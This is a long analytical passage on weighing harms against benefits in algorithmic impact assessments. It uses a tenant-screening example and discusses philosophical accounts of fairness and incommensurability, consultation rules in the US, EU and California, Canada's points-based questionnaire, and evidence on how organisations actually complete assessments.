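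Frick considers a harder case, in which a society holds a lottery to choose a few people, seizes them and performs deadly experiments on them to cure a common disease. The scheme might improve everyone's chance of survival, so everyone would have reason to favour it in advance. Frick replies that a plan with several stages is permissible only if each stage is, and nobody could justify the experiment to a person who had lost the lottery. In the letting example, the company doesn't know that it is making a mistake when it first refuses an applicant, so that stage may be permissible. A later stage fails if the applicant sends proof of ten years' paid rent and the company still refuses. On this reasoning, an appeal helps make the gamble fair, which the figures above don't capture.

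A workable compromise is to use prospects, but for the smallest groups an assessor could identify with reasonable effort. The system fails that standard even with safeguards. A member of the protected group can reject it because it leaves that person $50 worse off on average while other people get the benefit.

### A fair system of risks

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson reaches a similar result from a different starting point. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he begins with the idea that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. Taken strictly, this right would stop people from driving past one another's houses. Hansson therefore allows a person to be exposed to a risk if the risk belongs to an "equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". Drivers endanger their neighbours, but the neighbours may drive too, and most people are better off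 when everyone is allowed to drive.

Hansson's criterion puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. The company has to show each exposed person how the arrangement benefits them, whereas an analyst who adds up benefits has to find a harm large enough to stop the system. The company's own saving counts as a benefit to the applicant only if some of it reaches them.

The criterion also gives the company a target. For members of the protected group to break even, their expected loss must fall from $80 to $30, which means cutting the extra wrongful refusals in the group from 20 a year to no more than seven. Staff might achieve this by rechecking every refusal, if they caught 13 of the 20 mistakes. Paying each member of the group $50 would also work, at a cost of $100,000 a year, a fifth of the company's saving. But Hansson also requires the system to be equitable, so breaking even would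 not be enough while other applicants gained about $25 each.

Hansson's criterion is vulnerable because its result depends on which "system" one looks at. If it is the letting company's software, the protected group loses. If it is automated decision-making in general, an applicant's losses on flats might be offset by cheaper loans or quicker medical appointments. If it is modern society, almost everyone is better off than they would be alone, and the criterion forbids very little. A company would prefer a broad definition, while an applicant rejected by three landlords in a row, all using the same software, would have good reason to prefer a narrow one.

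### From a reason to a say

An assessor could apply all of these tests without speaking to an applicant. Scanlon's test concerns what people could reasonably reject, not what they do reject. The procedural form of the third view holds that affected people should help decide what counts as an impact and how much it matters, and that imagining their objections isn't enough.

For assessments of algorithms, the argument goes back to *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), by Jacob Metcalf and colleagues, who also wrote the Data & Society study. They argue that people choose the measures used to represent harms rather than discover them. If only the company and its regulator take part in choosing a measure, they may agree on one that suits them both but bears little relation to what people suffer.

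In the letting example, an assessor could arrive at the $8,000 by estimating the extra rent that a refused applicant pays elsewhere. Applicants might add the fees for further applications, the weeks on a friend's sofa, a child's change of school, or not being told why they were refused. If those items brought the figure to $13,000, the average applicant's expected loss would exceed $30 even with safeguards, and the system would fail for applicants as a whole, although the software and the error rate had not changed.

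The second argument for giving affected people a say is that companies have a conflict of interest. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) note in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* that experts or the companies themselves usually decide which impacts to count and how to respond, and that a company assessing its own product wants to profit from it. A company can't solve this by thinking harder about applicants' interests, because the conflict puts its judgement in doubt.

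Neither argument shows how much power affected people should have. If every affected person had a veto, no system could be used, and neither could the manual process it replaced. If only the protected group had a veto, it could block a system from which 8,000 other applicants, who are also affected, gain $25 each. Most advocates therefore ask for more power than an opinion poll gives, but less than a veto.

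### What the rules require

| Rule | Whom the organisation must involve | Whom it may involve | What it must do with their views |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's final rules | Staff who take part in the processing | Consumers, advocacy groups, bias experts, suppliers | Nothing specified |
| US federal memo of 2024 (withdrawn) | Affected communities, and the public where appropriate | Not limited | Use them in its decisions |
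| US federal memo of 2025 | End users and the public, by letting them submit feedback where appropriate | Affected groups, for example through hearings | Use them in its decisions |
| EU data protection law, Article 35 | People whose data it uses or their representatives, where appropriate | Not limited | Nothing specified |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Nobody | Representatives of affected groups, independent experts, civil society | Nothing specified |

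The final rules from California's privacy agency (CPPA, 2026) have a section on "stakeholder involvement". It requires a business to involve only its own employees. For instance, an employee who decides how the business will collect the data must give that information to the people doing the assessment. The business "may" also include outsiders, such as some of the consumers whose data it plans to use.

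The California Privacy Protection Agency also removed wording from an earlier version that connected outside parties with identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. In its statement of reasons, the agency says a business might include outsiders for other reasons, "such as to obtain relevant facts". Businesses may still ask applicants to help judge a risk, but the text no longer suggests this.

Consumers have more influence once a system is running. If many of them complain about a risk to their privacy, that can count as a material change, which obliges the business to update its assessment. The letting company's applicants could in principle force an update this way, but few would know what to complain about, because someone who is refused sees only one decision and can't tell that the system refuses people like them more often.

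From January 2027, California will also require businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions to handle individuals' requests for information about it and requests to opt out. The right to information is the "reason" half of the third view. But the rules cover only technology that replaces human decision-making, or very nearly does. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025), from an American privacy group, objected that a landlord could rely mainly on a score, have an employee look it over, and fall outside the definition. To fall outside it, the employee must know how to interpret the score, review other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision, but EPIC expects businesses to certify themselves out of the rules even where the review is a formality. It also points out that the public has little or no access to finished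 assessments, which makes them hard to contest.

The 2025 US federal memo requires agencies to let end users and the public submit feedback on high-impact AI, "where appropriate", and to use it in their decisions. Its suggested methods range from watching people use the system to holding public hearings, but an agency could comply with a comment box. The 2024 memo had told agencies to consult affected communities, including underserved ones, which requires an agency to find the people concerned rather than wait for them to submit feedback. The 2025 memo also requires agencies to give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". The official in charge of AI may waive either requirement for a particular system if it would seriously impede critical operations, but the agency must publish a summary of the waiver.

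Under Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must seek the views of the people whose data it uses, or of their representatives, "where appropriate" and without prejudice to commercial interests. European regulators went further in guidance from 2017, advising that an organisation should record why it decided not to ask, or its reasons for going against the views it received. This guidance comes closest to the third view because it obliges the organisation to answer people, even if only on paper.

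Article 27 of the AI Act contains no duty to consult. Consultation appears only in the act's explanatory *Recital 96*, which states that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups where appropriate, particularly in the public sector. The European Parliament's June 2023 version would have required all but smaller deployers to involve such representatives as far as possible and to give bodies such as equality agencies six weeks to respond, but the negotiators removed this too.

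### Calls for a stronger say

Since 2025 several organisations have tried to use guidance to recover what the AI Act's text lacks. They have focused mainly on the questionnaire that the Commission must produce for Article 27 assessments, because deployers will have to use it. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, called stakeholder involvement essential to these assessments and asked the Commission to consult the public on the questionnaire.

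The European Commission published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment on 16 November 2026 and will take comments until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The draft follows the structure of Article 27, whose six parts don't mention consultation. The Commission also invited volunteers to test the draft, but only deployers, each on one of its own systems. The trial will therefore show whether deployers find the form easy to complete, but not whether the people a system affects would think the answers describe them accurately.

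CECU, a Spanish consumer federation, makes the most ambitious proposal. In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), it argues that an assessment must involve deliberation among affected groups and experts, with a record that others can review, and that participants should be able to stop a deployment. It distinguishes how much power participants have, who they are, and how early they join, and it recommends that they join while an organisation is designing or buying the system. Timing may matter most in practice, because once the letting company has signed a three-year contract for the software, applicants can influence little except the wording of the refusal letter.

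CECU also compares existing methods. The Council of Europe's method, HUDERIA, includes stakeholder engagement and the option of stopping, though its engagement tools are still in development. The Catalan data protection authority's model fits the AI Act but gives no specific guidance on public participation. The preprint *Proposing PaFRIA* responds to the same gap by setting out a participatory process for Article 27.

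Federal rules in the United States have loosened, and the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) addresses the states instead. It argues that officials too often accept claims about public benefit at face value and go straight to deciding how to use a system. It recommends that they first decide whether to use it at all, and include the public in that decision. If consultation begins later, the public can only influence the safeguards.

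### Who takes part and what it changes

The case for giving affected people a say depends on the factual claim that participation brings in interests an assessor would otherwise miss. The evidence supports this claim only under some conditions.

Open invitations tend to attract people who are already well placed. In *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019), Katherine Levine Einstein and colleagues studied the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in towns around Boston. Speakers were more likely than other residents to be older, male and long-settled and to own their homes, and they overwhelmingly opposed new housing. Most of the people who would have lived in the new flats weren't there, since many didn't yet live in the town. The letting company would have the same problem. Next year's applicants don't know that they will apply, last year's refused applicants have moved on, and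 nobody can identify the 25. The easiest people to consult are current tenants, all of whom the system or the staff accepted.

Organised interests also do better once a consultation is under way. Jason and Susan Webb Yackee, in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 US federal rules. Agencies appeared to change final rules to suit business commenters but not others. These comment periods are more formal than anything in the table above, so a company's private consultation is unlikely to be more even-handed.

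Taking part also takes time, and the organisation often doesn't pay for it. Mona Sloane and colleagues, in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), warn that companies can extract work from people and present it as inclusion. In the letting example, if the company asked all 10,000 applicants to spend half an hour on a questionnaire, and their time was worth $20 an hour, the cost to them would be $100,000, as much as applicants as a group gain from the system with safeguards. A panel of 20 applicants, paid $200 a day for three days, would cost the company $12,000, or about 2 per cent of its saving, and the company would probably learn more from it. Neither the American nor the European rules require payment.

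The most common complaint is that consultation changes nothing. Sherry Arnstein, a former US government official, made it in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which put consultation on the fourth of eight rungs and classed it as tokenism unless citizens had some assurance that officials would act on their views. Fernando Delgado and colleagues similarly found in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) that most of the projects they examined asked people about narrow features of a system and left the main decisions to the designers. In Amsterdam, a council representing welfare clients opposed a fraud-detection system, but the city piloted it anyway. CECU, whose study included interviews with ten experts, reports little or no participation by affected groups in the less closely supervised assessments it reviewed, such as those under data protection law.

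Even researchers committed to participation keep much of the control. Barnett and colleagues asked members of the public to propose responses to harms that generative AI might cause in the news media, and asked a second group to rank them. The participants produced hundreds of proposals, which the researchers merged and trimmed to 228. The researchers had chosen the ten harms beforehand, using ratings from an earlier study. A policy expert on the team had replaced three of the top ten with harms that seemed more open to regulation, and changing job roles was among those dropped. GPT-4 wrote the scenarios that participants read. These choices are reasonable for a study that aims to inform policy-makers, but they are choices about what counts as an impact, and Metcalf and colleagues wanted to share those choices with the people affected.

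Participation has worked better where people had a defined task and could see its effect. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a charity that matches donated food to organisations in need. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a model of how they would make the matches, by choosing between pairs of cases. An algorithm then counted the models' choices as votes on where each donation should go. This distributed food more fairly than the charity's previous practice, and the exercise exposed inconsistencies in how staff had been deciding. The process came close to meeting the procedural form of the view, since the participants set the weights themselves. But they were the charity's partners and had a continuing reason to cooperate, which a landlord and a refused applicant do not.

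Asking people can also correct the theory. *Trading Off Accuracy and Explainability in AI Decision-Making* (2021), by Sabine van der Veer and colleagues, reports on two citizens' juries in England, which heard from experts before deliberating. For medical uses, the jurors preferred a more accurate system to one that could explain itself. For recruitment and criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. An assessor who assumed that people always put a reason first would have been wrong about the medical uses. Tenant screening resembles recruitment more than medicine, which suggests that applicants would want to know why the company refused them, even if that meant a few more mistakes. But the protected group bears most of the mistakes, and the company could find out whether its members would accept more of them only by asking.

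## Whether rights, money and convenience can be compared

Each of the three views requires someone to compare unlike things, such as the loss of a home and a firm's savings. Critics object that rights, money and convenience are "incommensurable". Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, notes that philosophers have used the word for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Three of these ideas matter for impact assessments, and an assessor can accept one without accepting the others.

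### No unit, no ranking, no price

The mildest claim is that two things have no common unit. Most people would rather have a stranger learn their shoe size than read their medical records, but nobody can say how many times worse the second would be. Ruth Chang, an American philosopher, reserves the word "incommensurable" for this lack of a unit, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. It limits an assessor little, because they can still say which of two harms is worse.

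The legal philosopher Joseph Raz meant something stronger, usually called incomparability. In his example, a person could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career is better, but they are not equally good either. An assessor facing two such options cannot rank them, even roughly.

A third idea is that even asking for a price is a mistake. Raz imagines someone who is indignant at being offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz's explanation is that refusing to treat companionship and money as exchangeable is part of what makes a person capable of companionship. He rejects the explanation that companionship is worth more than any sum, because then everyone who ever put money first would be acting against reason. The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues more generally that there may be no good reason to compare two goods, and that a comparison without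 any practical use is neither true nor false. For instance, it is pointless to rank every work of art, and it is sensible to decide on a whim how to spend a free Sunday afternoon.

Neither example fits a letting company, which has a practical reason to compare its options. Anderson's remaining example is closer. If saving a dying mother meant giving up a friendship, most people would think about what they owe each person rather than which relationship has more value. Similarly, the company owes applicants equal treatment but merely wants its $500,000 saving, and an assessor who enters both in one column hides that difference. Chang replies that people sometimes have to compare such goods, and that two goods can be comparable without sharing any single property.

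The strict view that rights always take priority over benefits implies that rights and money can be compared, because it ranks any violation of a right, however small, as worse than any loss of money. A critic therefore can't consistently hold both that the applicants' rights come first and that nobody can compare them with the company's saving.

### The extra $1,000

The best-known argument that some options cannot be ranked relies on a small improvement to one of them. Suppose the letting company's software reads a year of each applicant's bank transactions. Ignoring its errors, the only things at stake are the privacy of 10,000 people and the $500,000 the company would save. After careful thought, an assessor judges that neither the software nor manual screening is better overall.

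If the two options were equally good, any small advantage would make one of them better, just as a slightly lower price would decide between two suppliers of identical software. Raising the software's saving to $501,000 would then make it better than manual screening. But the assessor doesn't think another $1,000, or ten cents an applicant, would change the comparison, so the two options are not equally good. Since neither is better, the software is not better than, worse than or equal to manual screening.

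The argument depends on the assessor judging that neither option is better. If the assessor merely can't tell which is better, one of them may still be better. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, answers this objection with two examples. In the first, a person tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and finds that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant cup of the same tea still wouldn't taste better than the coffee. Nobody is in a better position to judge how the drinks taste to that person, so the person isn't missing some hidden fact. In the second, an appointments committee reads everything two philosophers have written, debates it at length and concludes that neither has shown more talent. The committee has positive evidence for that conclusion, not just a lack of evidence either way.

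Most assessors are worse placed than the drinker or the committee to judge whether a ranking exists. The applicants are the ones who lose privacy, so the assessor has no special authority over how bad the loss is, and usually hasn't studied the question exhaustively. Assessors who have never asked applicants what they fear from the disclosure, or found out who else can see the records, should suspect that they don't know enough before concluding that there is no ranking.

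Chang also gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on any particular judgement. Suppose that a saving of $10,000 clearly wouldn't justify reading the bank records, and that a saving of $50 million clearly would. If the saving rises from the first figure to the second a dollar at a time, it seems that no single dollar can turn the software from the worse option into the better one, so at some saving in between, the software must be neither better nor worse than manual screening. It can't be equally good there, because then 50 cents less would make it worse and 50 cents more would make it better, and a single dollar would have turned it from worse to better. Someone who thinks that no saving could justify reading the records will reject the example, but Chang needs only some pairs of options to work this way.

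If this is right, there is a range of savings over which the software and manual screening can't be ranked, instead of a single figure, such as $500,000 or $50 an applicant, at which the verdict changes. The software might be clearly worse if it saves less than $200,000, clearly better if it saves more than $2 million, and unranked in between. An assessor can still reach firm verdicts on most proposals.

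### Parity

Chang argues that two things can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good, which most philosophers had assumed was impossible. She calls this fourth relation being "on a par". Two options on a par differ in value, but the difference doesn't favour either.

The argument for parity starts with Mozart and Michelangelo, who were creative in such different ways that neither seems more creative. Even a slightly more creative Mozart wouldn't obviously be more creative than Michelangelo. But Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. A line of sculptors could run from the bad one up to Michelangelo, each differing slightly from the next in one respect. Chang holds that such a small difference can't make comparable things incomparable, so Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo.

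The same chain of reasoning applies to the letting example. Reading one day of an applicant's transactions is clearly comparable with a saving of $500,000, because most people would say that the saving matters more. Reading two days is hardly different. If adding one more day can never make the two incomparable, reading a full year of transactions is also comparable with the saving, even though neither matters more.

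The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz proposes that two options are on a par when a reasonable person may prefer either. Two assessors could then recommend opposite things about the same system without either making a mistake, so it matters more who the assessor is. Chang holds that a person can create a reason to choose one of two options on a par by committing to it. That is attractive for choosing a career, since the person who commits also lives with the result. In the letting example, though, the company would make the commitment and the applicants would give up their privacy.

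### Judges, heaps and blank boxes

People nevertheless rank such options every day. Courts weigh free speech against reputation, and Veel observes in *Incommensurability, Proportionality, and Rational Legal Decision-Making* that this kind of balancing is integral to constitutional law in many countries. The US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia compared it to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". The Brazilian constitutional lawyer Virgílio Afonso da Silva answers in *Comparing the Incommensurable* (2011) that balancing requires only comparison, and that things without a common unit may still be comparable.

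Scalia's joke works because it doesn't say in what respect to compare the line with the rock. Chang argues that no comparison makes sense without one. Nobody can say whether Mozart was simply better than Michelangelo, though one can ask which was the better composer. Many assessment forms have the same defect, because an instruction to decide whether "benefits outweigh risks" doesn't specify in what respect. An assessor could instead ask which option is the fairer way to choose tenants, or which the applicants have more reason to accept, and might get different answers.

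Da Silva's reply succeeds against the view that rights and money are never comparable, because some cases are easy. A company that published its applicants' medical records to save $10 would plainly be doing wrong. But a verdict in a hard case doesn't show that the judge found a ranking, because a judge has to decide for one party even if the arguments favour neither.

Another reply is that assessors get stuck because the word "better" is vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't help, because the word "bald" has no sharp boundary. The British philosopher John Broome thinks hard comparisons are like this. In his view, either one option is better or the two are equally good, but it is indeterminate which. On Raz's view, the claim that the software is better than manual screening is false, whereas on Broome's it may be neither true nor false.

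Broome's main argument uses a principle about comparisons. If it is false that manual screening is better, and not false that the software is better, then the software is better. If there were a range of savings within which neither option was better, its ends would surely be blurred. Near the upper end, it would be false that manual screening was better, and indeterminate, so not false, that the software was. The principle would then make the software better there, so that end wouldn't be blurred. Broome concludes that there is no range where neither option is better, only a range where it is indeterminate which is better. But critics have found many counterexamples to the principle, and these weaken the argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

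Vagueness also threatens Chang's chain argument for parity. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet removing grain after grain eventually does. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that Chang's argument relies on the same kind of reasoning about the phrase "comparable with". If the phrase is vague, the small steps prove nothing, and if it is precise, the comparison may well fail at one of the steps. Chang denies that the phrase is vague.

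An assessor can't avoid the dispute by declining to compare, because the company will still either buy the software or keep its staff. The outcome then depends on the rule that applies when nobody has ranked the options. If neither the benefits nor the risks outweigh the other, the software fails Colorado's test but doesn't trigger California's condition. Uncertain figures can produce the same difference between the two states, but here the results would differ even if the assessor knew every fact.

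### How Canada's questionnaire makes a scale

People can also create a common scale where none existed. Decathlon officials use a published table to convert a long jump and a 1,500-metre run into points. Athletes accept the total because they agreed to the table before competing, and because being the best decathlete means having the most points. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment also uses a points table, but the harms it covers matter whether or not anyone scores them.

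The questionnaire groups its risk questions into six areas, each with a maximum score. The Government of Canada explains that the value of each question depends on how much risk it introduces. Officials therefore had to judge how much the sensitivity of the data should count compared with, for example, whether a wrong decision can be reversed. They have since revised the scoring. An earlier version of the government's guidance gives quite different maximums, and *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) traces how the process and its scoring have evolved.

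| Area | What the questions cover | Earlier maximum | Current maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons, risk profile, legal authority | 27 (21%) | 22 (13%) |
| System | Capabilities, who built it | 0 | 17 (10%) |
| Algorithm | Whether staff can explain it, whether it learns | 6 (5%) | 15 (9%) |
| Decision | The type of decision | 7 (6%) | 8 (5%) |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, money, the environment | 42 (33%) | 52 (31%) |
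| Data | Personal information, its source and security | 44 (35%) | 55 (33%) |
| Total | | 126 | 169 |

A project that scores up to 25 per cent of the 169 points is in Level I, up to 50 per cent in Level II, up to 75 per cent in Level III, and anything higher in Level IV. Effects on people make up less than a third of the available points, so a system with the worst possible answers in the impact area and no points anywhere else would score 31 per cent. That is Level II, officially a "moderate impact". A real system that harmful would also score points in other areas, but it would need about 35 of them to reach Level III.

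Consider two invented federal systems. One decides who gets emergency rent support based on applicants' income, household size and rent, and a family it wrongly refuses may lose its home. The other analyses years of medical and bank records to choose which day to send people a routine reminder. The points below are also invented, but they stay within the maximum for each area.

| | Rent support | Reminder letters |
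|---|---|---|
| Impact | 40 | 10 |
| Data | 12 | 42 |
| The other four areas | 28 | 28 |
| Total | 80 | 80 |
| Share of 169 | 47% | 47% |
| Level | II | II |

Both systems are in Level II, so both departments get the same requirements that vary by level, such as the type of peer review and how much humans must be involved in decisions. A human who checks refusals could save a family's home. The people in the reminder system would gain far more if their department stopped collecting their medical records than from a human check.

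Adding the points also lets a reduction in one kind of harm offset an increase in another. If the rent support department took on more serious decisions, its impact score might rise from 40 to 50. If it also used less sensitive data, its data score might fall from 12 to 2. The total would still be 80 and the published level would not change, even though families would face a greater risk of losing their homes.

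If the two systems really have no ranking, no pair of scores can express this, since one number is always higher unless they are equal. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* makes this point about such items in general. The four levels are better than the points here, because raising one system's score from 80 to 81 doesn't move it out of Level II, just as an extra $1,000 didn't settle the choice for the letting company. But a few points matter a great deal near the boundary between levels. A project with 84 points is in Level II and one with 87 is in Level III.

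A department gets the full 15 per cent reduction for safeguards if it scores at least 62 of the 77 safeguard points, and no reduction otherwise. Consultation is worth at most 10 of those points, and data quality, fair procedure and privacy are worth the other 67, so a department can qualify without consulting anyone. Often the reduction does not change a project's level. The rent support system would fall from 80 points to 68, or 40 per cent of the maximum, and stay in Level II. A project with 160 risk points would fall to 136, or 80 per cent, and stay in Level IV.

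A department doesn't change its level by adopting the safeguards that level requires. The level can change only if the department completes a new assessment with updated information. Otherwise, a department could lower its level by meeting the requirements for that level, and would then no longer have to meet them.

The Canadian method adds up very different harms but never compares them with money or convenience. The benefits that a department records don't enter the score, so the rent support system would score 80 points whether it saved nothing, $500,000 or $50 million. A department that concludes a Level III system is worth having makes that judgement separately from the score.

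The method is defensible for its limited purpose, which is to help officials decide how many precautions a project needs. A crude scale that every department applies in the same way may serve them better than thousands of separate written assessments. The score misleads readers who take two systems with 80 points to be equally harmful, or who take Level II to mean that the benefits justify the harm.

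### What to put on the form

Someone who thinks only that there is no common unit would stop adding unlike harms together, but would keep comparing them. *"Balancing as reasoning" and the problems of legally unaided adjudication* (2014) interprets balancing in this way. To balance privacy against security, on this account, is to make a moral argument about how much of each deserves protection, and it need not involve measuring anything. A form could therefore leave space for reasons and have the assessor compare options two at a time. Suppose the letting company has four:

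| Option | What it collects | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| Manual screening | References only | None |
| Software A | Twelve months of transactions | $500,000 |
| Software B | Three months of transactions | $500,000 |
| Software C | One payslip | $480,000 |

Software B beats A, since it saves as much and reveals less. Comparing B with C, the assessor may well decide that $20,000, or $2 an applicant, doesn't justify reading three months of 10,000 people's transactions. The remaining choice, between C and manual screening, may be hard, but it is about payslips, while the company first proposed reading a year of bank records. The assessor has narrowed the options this far without putting a price on privacy.

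Someone who thinks the last two options have no ranking needs a rule for choosing between them. Sen's rule is to accept any option that no other option beats, so the company could take either. But applying this rule repeatedly can do harm. Suppose the company adopts software B in the first year, returns to manual screening in the second after complaints, and adopts software A in the third. If neither product ranks above or below manual screening, Sen's rule allows each switch, provided that only the two options involved are available at the time. Yet the company ends up with software that collects four times as much data as B for the same saving. Broome's solution is that anyone who chose manual screening over B has in effect also rejected A, and may adopt A later only by disowning the earlier choice. On a form, this would mean recording the options the company turned down and, at the next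 update, explaining why turning them down was wrong.

Rabinowicz's account of parity suggests another addition. If people can reasonably prefer either C or manual screening, the company has no better claim than its applicants to choose between them, so a panel of applicants could decide. This would give applicants real influence without a veto over every system.

Someone who believes that certain things should have no price would leave them out of the comparison and set minimum conditions instead. The case for this is weaker for ordinary data than for equal treatment. People hand over their shopping history for a discount without indignation, but if the letting company offered members of the protected group $200 each to accept worse odds of getting a flat, many would react as Raz's spouse did. A form might therefore set a condition, such as that the system must not increase the protected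 group's chance of a wrongful refusal, instead of including a box for the dollar value of discrimination.

Economists object that a condition implies a price anyway. Suppose a regulator allows a company ten extra wrongful refusals a year. Cutting the number from eleven to ten costs $50,000, and cutting it to nine would cost another $60,000. The regulator has in effect valued a refusal at between $50,000 and $60,000. Anderson could accept the arithmetic but deny that the regulator chose the limit for that reason. The regulator may have asked what the company owes applicants and how much it can reasonably do, and the figure merely follows from the answer. The figure is still useful, because if a second regulator's condition implies $5 million a refusal, one of them has probably made a mistake.

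### What evidence could change

Experiments could test part of the dispute. Researchers could give 50 assessors the same file on the bank-records software, varying only the saving, and repeat this a month later. If each assessor switched from rejecting the software to accepting it at a definite figure, and at the same figure both times, they would seem to have a ranking. If most were undecided across a wide range, and an extra $1,000 never led them to decide, this would support the judgements behind the small-improvement argument. The researchers could then tell the assessors more about what bank records reveal and how often they leak. If the range shrank, this would suggest that ignorance had caused much of their indecision.

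The experiment couldn't distinguish Chang's view from Raz's or Broome's, because an assessor hesitates and ignores small improvements whether two options are on a par, incomparable or a vague case of "better". Philosophers have to choose among these explanations by argument, but an assessor usually doesn't, because all three permit comparing options in pairs and discarding any that is worse than another.

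Evidence also can't show whether it is wrong to ask for a price. A survey might find that most members of the protected group would accept $200 for worse odds of getting a flat. The company would then know how much to offer, but people who think the offer itself is wrong would have no reason to change their minds.

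## How assessments are filled in

Most organisations do not publish their AI impact assessments, so researchers have had to rely on interviews, volunteers and the assessments that a few governments publish. This evidence suggests that assessors seldom weigh benefits against harms. Many describe the benefits in general terms and leave most of the possible harms unnamed.

### What organisations told the EU's rights agency

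The widest set of interviews comes from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025). The agency held 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden between summer 2024 and early 2025. Eleven interviewees worked for developers, ten for deployers and five for organisations that were both. The other twelve were experts, such as academics and staff of human rights bodies. The interviewees discussed systems for asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. Separately, 18 members of the public gave their views in short interviews or small groups.

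None of the developers and deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They looked at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risk, and some also tested for bias. One deployer used software to search for information about asylum seekers' home countries. Its representative said one of the "unspoken premises" was that the system did not compromise the rights to asylum, a fair trial and non-discrimination. A deployer of employment software measured bias by gender and age, which raised awareness in the organisation but led to no new process or policy.

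Most interviewees thought only of privacy and discrimination. Nobody working on education systems mentioned the right to education, and nobody working on public benefits mentioned the right to social assistance. A school that checks its reading software only for privacy and bias could miss the most direct harm, which is that teachers expect too little of a child the software has wrongly rated as a slow reader.

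Some interviewees saw no harm because a person made the final decision. One system picks out security-related information from asylum hearings, which officials can then pass to the security authorities. Its developer ruled out any effect on the right to asylum, since the system does not influence the decision on the application. A deployer of the same system said that individuals "rarely incriminate themselves". But a deployer in the asylum field also told the agency that the security authorities never report back on what they do with the material, so the deployer's staff cannot tell how it is used.

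The study has clear limits. The agency had trouble finding participants, promised them anonymity and does not treat them as representative. Article 27 of the AI Act did not yet apply and its template did not exist, so the interviews cover what organisations did before they had to assess rights. But organisations willing to discuss rights with a rights agency were probably more attentive to rights than most, so the lack of any structured assessment among them is more striking.

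### What Canada lists and what it assesses

Canada publishes more about its use of AI than most governments do. In November 2025 it released a register of AI systems in federal departments. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 entries. One of the four researchers coded the descriptions using a framework for public-sector algorithms, and the group settled doubtful cases by discussion. They did not measure how far separate coders would have agreed.

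They found that 86 per cent of the systems are for internal use, usually with efficiency as the stated aim. About a fifth use personal information, and nearly a quarter of the entries do not specify what data the system uses. Few entries explain what staff may decide for themselves or how staff learn to interpret a system's output. Some acknowledge uncertainty by describing a system as a pilot, but many do not mention that the system could make errors, even when it classifies or summarises.

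These findings describe a register of short catalogue entries, not the assessments themselves. According to the OECD, officials assembled the register from existing sources, including algorithmic impact assessments and answers to parliamentary questions. A department may have discussed uncertainty at length in its assessment and left it out of the entry. The register can show what the government chose to tell the public about its systems, but not how carefully anyone examined them.

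Departments have published far fewer assessments. Kaye put the number at 22 in August 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department. Since then, departments have posted assessments on the Open Government Portal for a border agency's remote reporting program, facial recognition for passports (August 2025) and study permit extensions (November 2025). In March 2026 the government's pay office published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), Compensation Virtual Assistant (CVA)* (2026), on software that helps staff handle pay cases. That makes at least 26, unless departments have withdrawn some or one of these replaced an older version. The gap between 26 and 409 does not show that departments broke the rules, because the register includes chatbots and research tools that make no decisions about people, and 44 per cent of its systems are still in development.

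The four assessments below are examples from employment insurance, visas, border checks and employers' records. They cannot show how a typical department fills in the form.

### A backlog of benefit claims

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* is the completed form for a model that sorts employment insurance claims. When new information arrives about a claim, an officer has to recalculate the benefit. About 300,000 of these tasks arise in an ordinary year, and the number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic. For old, inactive claims, the model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department closes the claims with no predicted change and has officers concentrate on the rest.

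The department claims the system will benefit its officers, who will have less work, and claimants, whose important cases will get attention. It rates the system "very effective" at meeting clients' needs. The form contains no estimate of the hours saved or of how long claimants wait now.

A senior economic analyst in the branch that runs the benefits filled in the assessment, and answered six different questions with the same two sentences about reducing the backlog. The analyst gave them as the public benefit, the expected improvement and the reason for preferring automation. The analyst also used them to explain why any effects on people would be brief and reversible, why effects on rights would be small, and why effects on equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy would be small. Another passage, about freeing officers for work that needs their skills, appears word for word as the reason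 the model will hardly affect anyone's health and the reason it will hardly affect the environment.

A shorter queue is a reason to want the model, but it isn't evidence that the model doesn't harm anyone's dignity. The analyst answered questions about harm by restating the benefit, and the scoring did not prevent this.

The answer to a question about trade-offs between clients' interests and the programme's objectives begins "No trade-offs." Yet the model gives priority to claims where a recalculation would change the benefit, whether up or down. Claimants who received too little get their money sooner, and those who received too much get a demand for repayment sooner. The programme may be entitled to that repayment, but its interest conflicts with that of the claimants who must repay.

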